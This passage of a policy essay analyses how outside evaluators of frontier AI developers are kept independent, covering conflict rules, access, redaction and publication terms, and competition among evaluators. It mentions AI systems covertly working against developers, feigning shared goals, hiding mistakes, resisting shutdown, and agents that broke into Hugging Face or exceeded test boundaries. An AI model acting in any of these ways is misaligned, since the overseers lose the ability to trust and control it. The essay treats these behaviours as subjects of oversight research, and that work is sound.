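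Procedure can limit the damage too. Under UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, assessors of medical AI systems fix their scenarios and scoring criteria before they see a system's outputs, so an assessor with a conflict can't relax the standard after a bad result. This works well for planned tests, but not for investigations like METR's, where the most important questions often come up along the way.

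### Twelve organizations and six rules

The next table shows how quickly strict rules could empty the pool. It starts with twelve organizations, A to L, the same number as the Forum has members. The organizations and their conflicts are invented. Each has one person able to lead the evaluation, and the staff rules apply to that person.

| Rule | Organizations that break it | Newly excluded | Still eligible |
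|---|---|---|---|
| No investment from a developer | K | 1 | 11 |
| No advisory work for the same developer | F, G, L | 3 | 8 |
| No other business with developers | G, H, I, K | 2 | 6 |
| No shares in a developer | B, C, D, E, I, L | 4 | 2 |
| Two years since working for a developer | C, D, E, J, L | 1 | 1 |
| No current job talks with a developer | L | 0 | 1 |

Only A remains eligible. The ban on shares has the largest effect, because six organizations break it and four of them had passed the earlier rules. The cooling-off period seems to have a smaller effect partly because it comes later. If it came before the ban on shares, it would exclude four organizations and the ban would exclude only one more.

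The ban on shares and the cooling-off period overlap because recent employees also tend to own shares, so relaxing either rule alone achieves little. Dropping only the ban on shares makes B eligible again, and dropping only the cooling-off period makes J eligible again. Dropping both brings back B, C, D, E and J, for a total of six eligible organizations. A regulator that wanted a larger pool would need to replace both rules, for example by requiring people to sell their shares on a schedule and barring them only from evaluating their former employer.

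The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each organization has only one qualified leader. If B, C, D, E and J could each put someone without a conflict in charge, they would all pass, and the pool would again have six members without any change to the rules. Training a second leader at each organization might therefore do more for independence than debating the length of the cooling-off period, though in specialised fields that second person may not exist yet. If A, the only organization that currently passes, specialises in biology, nobody on the final list can look for scheming.

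The rule about job talks excludes no additional organizations in the table because the only one that breaks it already fails three other rules. It would also be one of the easiest to follow in practice, since an evaluator can take one person off a project or ask them to postpone the talks. The rules against advisory work and other business would be harder to follow because they require organizations to give up income. Some might choose to keep the income and stop evaluating.

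### What happened to Europe's medical-device inspectors

The European Union has tried stricter entry rules for private inspectors on a large scale. Manufacturers choose and pay private organizations called notified bodies to check their medical devices before sale, except for most of the lowest-risk devices. In 2010 French regulators discovered that the implant maker PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A notified body had certified PIP's quality system. In 2017 the EU passed a new Medical Device Regulation, which strengthened the requirements on independence and in-house expertise and made every notified body apply for approval again.

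Roughly 80 notified bodies worked under the old rules in the early 2010s. Only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021, and only 36 had it by the end of 2022. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

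In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of higher-risk devices until the end of 2027 to get new certificates, and manufacturers of lower-risk devices until the end of 2028, if they met certain conditions. Without the extension, hospitals might have lost devices they relied on. But it also let many devices stay on sale for years longer under certificates from the system the EU was trying to replace. The number of notified bodies recovered to about 50 by 2025, and that December the Commission proposed simplifying the rules, including by removing the five-year limit on certificates.

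Conflict rules were probably not the main cause of the backlog. Notified bodies also had to prove their medical expertise, manufacturers had to supply more evidence, and the pandemic and Britain's departure from the EU disrupted the transition. The episode does show that a regulator can raise entry standards faster than qualified organizations can meet them, and may then have to relax its deadlines.

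The risk is greater in frontier AI because the pool starts much smaller. If a pool of twelve evaluators shrank in the same proportion as the notified bodies had by May 2021, only three would be left. A heart valve that changed little could also stay on sale for a few more years under an old certificate, but a new AI model may differ greatly from the one an evaluator tested six months earlier. A government with a backlog would therefore have to delay the release or let the developer go ahead without an evaluation.

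Legislators could avoid some of this by approving evaluators before the duty to hire one begins, and by phasing in the strictest rules as the pool grows. Illinois, whose audits start in 2028, still has time to do so. The EU may also have to decide how much to demand of evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have.

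### Disclosure as a cheaper rule

Disclosing conflicts of interest excludes no evaluators, which makes it attractive when there are few of them, but it relies on readers discounting a conflicted report by about the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people do this. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other participants who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

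Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when nobody disclosed how they were paid and about $24 when the person guessing knew, so disclosure made the advice more biased. People discounted advice from an adviser with a disclosed conflict, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

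The experiment isn't a close match for AI evaluation, because its advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, while an evaluator that exaggerates in public may have to defend its work for years. An evaluator might become more careful after disclosing a conflict, because it expects critics to check. But readers of an AI evaluation would find it even harder to adjust for a disclosed conflict. Someone who learns that an evaluator owns shares in Anthropic can't tell whether the report would otherwise have been slightly less favorable or alarming. With so few evaluators, they usually can't turn to a second report by someone without a conflict.

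Disclosure can also lead people to avoid conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to refuse it when they would have to disclose it. This suggests that disclosure should be more useful against conflicts evaluators can turn down, such as consulting work and job talks, than against shares from an old job that they can't sell. With those shares, disclosure mostly leaves readers to account for the conflict themselves.

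Conflict disclosures would be more useful if they went to somebody who could act on them, such as checkers who repeat a sample of evaluations. In Gujarat, back-checkers repeated a random 20% of auditors' pollution readings. If a quarter of AI evaluations involved a disclosed conflict, checkers could repeat half of those and 10% of the rest with the same total effort (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%). Suppose an evaluator that softened a finding had a 10% chance of exposure without back-checks, and that a back-check always caught it. Its chance of exposure would rise to 55% if it had disclosed a conflict and 19% if it had not. Evaluators would then have a reason to hide their conflicts, so the penalty for hiding one would have to be larger than the inconvenience of an extra check. The scheme would also fail if developers could choose which evaluations the checkers repeat.

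## Access and publication rights inside the developer

Even an evaluator with secure funding and no conflicts of interest sees only what the developer shows it, and may not be free to publish all of that. In the autumn of 2026, two developers made some of their terms public. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees were working inside the company, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. METR and Redwood Research had tried an embedded evaluation at OpenAI that summer, with less freedom to publish.

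### Who comes in and what they may study

Both companies chose their own evaluators. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in it and don't depend on it for money or operations. It also wants them to understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. It isn't clear that Accenture meets the financial condition, since Anthropic pays it directly.

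Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact their reports. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review, so it will be judging SecureBio's work on a review whose publication it must also approve.

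Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team. A company has good reason to check people who will handle its secrets, but this power would let it reject someone who was strict in an earlier evaluation. A contract could limit this by allowing refusals only for stated reasons, such as a failed security check.

Each evaluator then agrees on a scope with the developer. OpenAI's four agreements differ greatly, judging by the company's announcement and the evaluators' statements, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length.

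| Evaluator | What it studies at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, with a second study awaiting agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
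| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within the run, test versions of the model saved during training and read OpenAI's monitoring records. But OpenAI chose the run and acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to look, but METR could miss a problem that appeared only in a smaller one.

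Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's main protection against a narrow scope is that its two public reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor would be expected to check this, and it is the question most likely to embarrass the company.

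### Systems and records

At Anthropic, METR's six staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

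These exclusions could still hide something important, such as an architecture that makes a model harder to monitor by letting it do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. A company could also widen the legal exclusion by having its lawyers run incident reviews. But the categories are fairly easy to check because they concern what a record contains, not why the company wants to withhold it.

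Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI will supply relevant code, training data and records of training runs, but it can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It has agreed not to conceal data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to enforce because it concerns OpenAI's motives. If a training log revealed both a valuable technique and an embarrassing failure, OpenAI could honestly cite the technique as its reason for withholding the log. Apollo couldn't judge that explanation without seeing the log.

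Training records matter because a model's behaviour in a test can have more than one cause. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that has tested whether models resist being shut down, said that when a model does well on such a test, only someone with the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* relays his point and reports that Apollo itself considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent evaluation. Apollo has agreed to less access than that.

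Access to records is of limited use without time to read them. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The three of them had at most 18 working days in total, so they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Apollo's six people will have much more time, about 500 working days between them over four months.

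This arrangement may still be inadequate. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that METR's six staff at Anthropic would spend most of their capacity "just keeping up" with internal documents. He was drawing on experience of security audits and hadn't studied this arrangement, but the problem is plausible. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited time, information and access to models. They also note that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A contract could set a date for delivering records and extend the evaluation by a day for each day they are late.

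### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She thinks only two of OpenAI's four assessors can really talk to staff, and says none of them can read Slack, which employees use to message one another.

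OpenAI draws up the list of employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If somebody who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also has to send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would protect an employee who has bad news to report far better than an assessor's right to request a meeting.

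Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. If it couldn't find the gap, perhaps because that weekend fell outside the agreed period, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

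There is a reasonable case for attestation, since employees can be mistaken and a company may be more careful with a formal statement than with a casual answer. But a report that OpenAI declined to confirm something is much less informative than a report that the monitoring was off. Asking for attestation also reveals to OpenAI what somebody has disclosed, and with a short list of approved interviewees, OpenAI might easily guess who. Apollo could make guessing harder by submitting many claims together, including some it had found in the records.

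Employees have had more reason to worry about being identified since OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on safety, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

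Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers say in their public letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI disputes their account. It alleges policy violations and says its investigation also uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. The company says its decisions had nothing to do with anyone raising safety concerns, and that it has never fired anyone for raising them. It also says it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of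 trust’* reproduces its statement.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI hasn't said what the three shared or with whom. The employees might have broken a real rule, and the rule might also have been too vague for people whose work included talking to evaluators. Either way, their former colleagues don't know exactly what is safe to say. OpenAI could address this without reopening the dismissals by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to discipline anyone who keeps to it. Anthropic's encouragement to share information freely helps, but it is weaker than such a promise.

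### Drafts and redactions

The developer usually reviews the evaluator's draft report for confidential information. A redaction right lets the developer remove specified information from the report. Its effect depends largely on whether readers can find out that the developer has used it.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a summer pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact it. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions but said they expected more transparency in future.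 Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed something important.

METR had better terms for the Hugging Face investigation, which also involved OpenAI and took place partly in the same summer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. METR's earlier report on four developers includes a similar statement. According to METR (2026), those companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. OpenAI had already accepted better terms than the pilot's, which suggests that evaluators have to negotiate for the same rights each time.

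The autumn agreements restore some of this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information only in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has required too much redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

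A developer that removes the evidence from a report but leaves the conclusion probably hurts new evaluators most. If METR writes that a safeguard fails and OpenAI removes the logs, many readers will still believe METR because they know its record. They have less reason to believe an unknown organization whose logs were removed, and OpenAI could dismiss its finding more easily.

An outside organization that has seen the unredacted report could review the redactions. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Although that report was a developer's, another organization could check the redactions in an evaluator's report in much the same way. The developer would have to trust one more outsider with its secrets, but only for a few days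 and to answer a specific question.

Redaction statements do not cover what an evaluator chooses to tone down. METR and Redwood said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, that risk shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

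This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence what evaluators write. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page concluded that the report was not independent in any sense, since OpenAI could have ended the arrangement or refused access later. That seems too strong, because the report revealed the scale of an incident that badly damaged OpenAI, and its writers volunteered the information about their own incentives. They also described a concern about developers in general, which is less selfish than protecting METR's next invitation but would soften a report in the same way. Evaluators could let readers judge for themselves by publishing a list of the changes they made at the developer's request.

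### Publication and the contract talks

In September 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

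Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot didn't follow that practice.

Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but a broad definition of "confidential" can give the developer a veto over publication. If everything an evaluator learns on the premises counts as confidential, the evaluator needs permission for almost every sentence it publishes. Narrow redaction categories therefore make Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings more meaningful.

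A developer without a veto can still delay a report until the model it concerns is out of date. METR's October proposal asked for timely publication as well as openness about redactions and about limits on access. A simple way to prevent delays would be to let the evaluator publish if the developer hasn't requested redactions within, say, two weeks.

Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can publish bad news and keep its access. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the account did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has announced for any evaluator. This suggests that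 p, the added chance that an adverse finding ends the relationship, is low in the earlier condition for softening a finding. But it is only one case, and by October Anthropic had publicly promised to bring evaluators in and had few other credible ones to choose from. METR's criticism also concerned the quality of an argument, which is an easier test than a finding that would delay a valuable release.

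### OpenAI's pledge and its critics

On September 12, after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI offered pilots on selected models and questions, with approved interviewees and no access to Slack. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why, given Altman's public commitment, and that nobody had a good answer.

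OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company's announcement also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord doesn't specify how outside reviews should work, so OpenAI can plausibly meet it while falling short of what Altman promised.

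Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as useful work by credible organizations, but says they don't meet the pledge. That seems right for now. OpenAI's defence would be stronger if it had said when it expected to offer employee-like access, or what results it needed from the pilots first. Without either, evaluators can't tell whether the limits on access are temporary or permanent. They also couldn't hold OpenAI to the original promise, because Altman had made it publicly without addressing it to anyone specific.

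### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. Their training methods are very valuable to rivals, especially when the developers are seeking trillion-dollar stock market valuations. Some internal information could also help malicious users. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who knew both companies' methods could accidentally reveal something, perhaps just by asking a well-informed question.

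Outside evaluators can be a security risk too. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's public-facing systems in the second. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. These incidents justify security requirements for evaluators, but they don't show that developers are safer on their own, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

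Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting what their own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a closed group within METR can see. METR's team at Anthropic is one such group, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work.

Silos tie up a large share of a small organization's staff. The six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff. Separate teams of that size at four developers would need 24 people, about half of METR. Staff in one silo also can't ask colleagues in another whether they have seen the same problem, so the evaluator loses one of the main advantages of working with several developers.

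The companies have discussed a stricter rule, a ban on working for rivals. If it applied to whole organizations, METR could not have accepted OpenAI's November agreement while its team was at Anthropic. A ban that applied only to individuals, combined with silos, would protect most of the same secrets without forcing METR to choose between the two companies. Under another measure, the developer's employees would observe embedded teams as they work. This might prevent a leak, but few employees would criticise the developer to the evaluators with a colleague in the room.

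According to Reuters' sources, the hardest disputes arise when the same information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Evaluators can sometimes report that a model learned to hide its mistakes during training without disclosing the details of that training. But if the danger comes from a particular training method, readers may need to know something about the method to judge whether the developer has fixed the problem.

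### Protecting both sides' secrets

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model to pass them, and the score is then poor evidence of how dangerous the model is. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, a 2025 position paper, argues that an effective evaluation has to protect the evaluator's privacy as well as the model owner's. The paper calls this the mutual privacy problem and explores cryptographic and hardware solutions.

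One hardware solution would be a sealed computing environment. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its tests, and neither can inspect the other's material. Only an agreed result, such as a score, comes out. The evaluator would also need proof that the developer had loaded the right model. Somebody could check this by comparing the loaded model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its files, with the fingerprint of the model that the developer actually uses. Calculating directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is very slow for large models.

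Methods like these suit a fixed set of questions, such as many of those used in biology testing. They could also reduce the need to limit evaluators' work for rivals, since an evaluator can't leak a model it has never been able to inspect. They are much less useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance what it is looking for, because a system that releases only a score doesn't let the evaluator interview employees or follow up on a suspicious training record.

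Embedded evaluation currently protects the developer more than the evaluator. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's hardware, as the researchers in the OpenAI pilot did, and a company can usually monitor its own machines. It could learn which records the evaluators had opened and which tests they were preparing. Nothing public suggests that either company has misused this ability, but an evaluator may want to design its most sensitive tests elsewhere and bring them in only when ready to run them.

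### Terms that work when neither side has a replacement

An evaluator will rarely sue a developer that it needs for its next project. In a thin market, the most reliable contract terms are therefore those the evaluator can use without the developer's help. For example, METR can publish a finding, say what it couldn't see or question a redaction without waiting for Anthropic to act. Rights to complete records, timely interviews or fair attestations are weaker because the developer can delay compliance or interpret the rights narrowly, and a lone evaluator has little leverage beyond the threat of criticism in its report.

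Even an evaluator with the stronger rights can lose its next invitation by using them. The length of the agreement and the notice needed to end it may therefore matter as much as the wording on redactions. Neither Reuters nor Clubic reports how long METR will stay at Anthropic or how quickly the company could end the arrangement.

Guaranteed access time would reduce an evaluator's incentive to soften adverse findings. In the earlier example, the relationship was worth 10 and an adverse finding carried a 50% chance of losing it, so reporting the finding put 5 at risk, against an expected loss of 3 from being exposed for softening it. If a contract guaranteed half the relationship's value whatever the evaluator reported, only the other 5 would depend on the developer's goodwill. Reporting the finding would then put 2.5 at risk, which is less than 3, so the evaluator would no longer be tempted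 to soften it. If the contract had a fixed end date, the guaranteed share would shrink over time, and by the final report the whole 10 would depend on goodwill again. A rolling notice period would avoid this. If the developer always had to give two years' notice, the evaluator would have two more years of access whenever it published.

OpenAI's pilots offer nothing like that. Four months is long enough for Apollo to learn how OpenAI works and produce two reports, but both will come out when Apollo has the most reason to hope for an extension. Short agreements also make it risky for an evaluator to hire and train people for one developer's systems. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, when the developer may have the most to hide, an evaluator can begin work only if the developer invites it back.

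Anthropic has urged other frontier developers to follow its example. But these agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and a developer that expects an unfavourable report can decline to host an evaluator.

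## Multiple evaluators, new entrants and competition

A single evaluator working inside a developer can miss a danger or play it down, and few outsiders have the access to notice. Having several evaluators examine the same developer would provide a check on that evaluator's work and can improve the evidence about the developer. New evaluators entering the market would also give developers more choice, which can make the evidence worse if developers use it to find a lenient evaluator.

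### What another evaluator adds

Suppose an evaluator has a 70% chance of finding a certain danger. If a second, equally good evaluator makes independent errors, the chance that both miss the danger is 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so the chance that at least one finds it is 91%.

Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If a developer withholds the same training records from both evaluators, both will miss any danger that only those records reveal. Let s be the chance that the danger lies in such a shared blind spot. If each evaluator still misses 30% of dangers overall, the chance that both miss this one is

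s + (0.3 − s)² / (1 − s)

| Chance of a shared blind spot (s) | One evaluator finds the danger | At least one of two finds it | At least one of three finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 10% | 70% | 86% | 89% |
| 20% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With a 20% blind spot, the second evaluator raises the chance of finding the danger by about nine percentage points, and the third raises it by about one. Adding more evaluators can never raise it above 80%. But a single evaluator that persuaded the developer to hand over the missing records would find the danger 87.5% of the time. Better access for one evaluator can therefore be worth more than any number of extra evaluators with the same limits.

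Besides facing the same limits on access, evaluators can have the same blind spots because they share funders, former employers or tools. If two evaluators used the same AI model to read a developer's records, they would probably overlook some of the same passages. It is unclear how large s is in practice. One way to estimate it would be to plant known flaws in a model and see whether different evaluators miss the same ones.

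A second evaluator can also discourage the first from softening its findings. In the earlier example, reporting an adverse finding put 5 at risk, while softening it carried an expected loss of 3 (a 10% chance of losing 30). Suppose an honest second evaluator would report the same danger 70% of the time, and readers would then conclude half the time that the first had held something back. The chance of exposure rises to about 42% and the expected loss from softening to about 12, well above 5. But if the second evaluator softens its findings too, the first still expects to lose only 3. Each evaluator therefore has a reason to match what it expects the other to do, whether that is reporting honestly or softening.

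OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators cover more areas than an agreement with one would, but they provide little redundancy because the four mostly study different things. If one evaluator misses a danger in its own area, the others may never look there.

Putting two teams at each developer would use a lot of scarce staff. With teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic, covering five developers would take 30 people with one team at each and 60 with two, which is more than METR's full-time staff. A spare team would usually do more good at a developer that no outsider examines. It would raise the chance that an outsider finds the danger from zero to 70% there, but would add only nine percentage points at a developer with an existing team and a 20% blind spot. A second team makes more sense where one developer's models are much more dangerous than the others', or where it repeats only a sample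 of the work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

### Why more choice can produce worse reports

Extra evaluators help the public only if the developer can't hide the reports it dislikes. The next table again assumes honest evaluators that each miss the danger 30% of the time, with independent errors. A "clean" report is one that doesn't mention the danger.

| Evaluators | Every report is clean | At least one report is clean |
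|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% |
| 3 | 3% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

The middle column gives the chance that the public hears nothing about the danger if all the reports are published, and the right-hand column gives that chance if the developer can publish one report and suppress the rest. Going from one evaluator to three nearly eliminates the chance in the first case and more than doubles it in the second, although the evaluators are equally honest and competent in both.

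*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this kind of shopping. An issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default. A rating agency sets its fee, receives an imperfect signal about the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust whatever rating they see.

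Nobody pays for a bad rating, so the agency is tempted to call a bad investment good. In the model it does so when

fee > accuracy of the signal × chance that a bad investment defaults × future profits

The right side is the expected cost of lying. Investors discover the lie only if the investment really is bad and then defaults. They then ignore the agency, which loses its future profits. With invented figures of 80% accuracy, a 50% chance that a bad investment defaults and future profits of 10, the expected cost of lying is 4. The agency would therefore lie if it could charge 5, but not if it could charge only 3.

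A competitor lowers both sides of this condition. The fee falls because a second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, and a lower fee makes lying less tempting. But future profits also fall, so the agency has less to lose. If competition cut the fee from 3 to 2.5 and future profits from 10 to 5, the expected cost of lying would drop to 2 and the honest agency would start to lie. In a two-period version of the model, which determines the agencies' future profits itself, the two effects cancel out and competition does not change how honest the agencies are.

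Competition does harm in the model because issuers can shop for ratings even when the agencies are honest. With two agencies, the issuer of a bad investment has two chances of getting a good rating by mistake. Bolton and colleagues find that an honest monopoly produces more total benefit than two honest competitors if enough investors are trusting. Two honest agencies do better than a monopoly that inflates its ratings, but that comparison arises in the model only when few investors are trusting.

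The model also suggests remedies that don't involve reducing the number of agencies. If issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies whatever the result, agencies would have no reason to inflate ratings and issuers couldn't shop for them. Payment in advance would also remove the reason to inflate, and compulsory disclosure of every rating would also stop the shopping. However, an agency that has already been paid has little reason to spend money on accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues think somebody would also have to oversee its methods. The same problem could affect AI evaluators on fixed fees.

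### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) changed as a third agency, Fitch, expanded in a market the two had long dominated. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences in their analysis of data from 1995 to 2006.

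Ratings got worse on all three of Becker and Milbourn's measures. They became more generous. A 14-point rise in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to about one in nine in comparisons of the same company over time, and to one in 17 for individual bonds. Ratings also tracked bond yields less closely.

The third measure, how well S&P's ratings predicted default, changed much more. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, so the ratings were much worse at separating risky companies from safe ones.

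Ratings shopping can't easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. This is close to DeAngelo's idea of collateral, except that here new entrants shrink existing firms' collateral.

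Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings were getting worse for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted default just as well in those industries, which suggests that default hadn't become harder to predict. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the effect of competition on ratings, using the same measure of competition, and tried to control for other causes.

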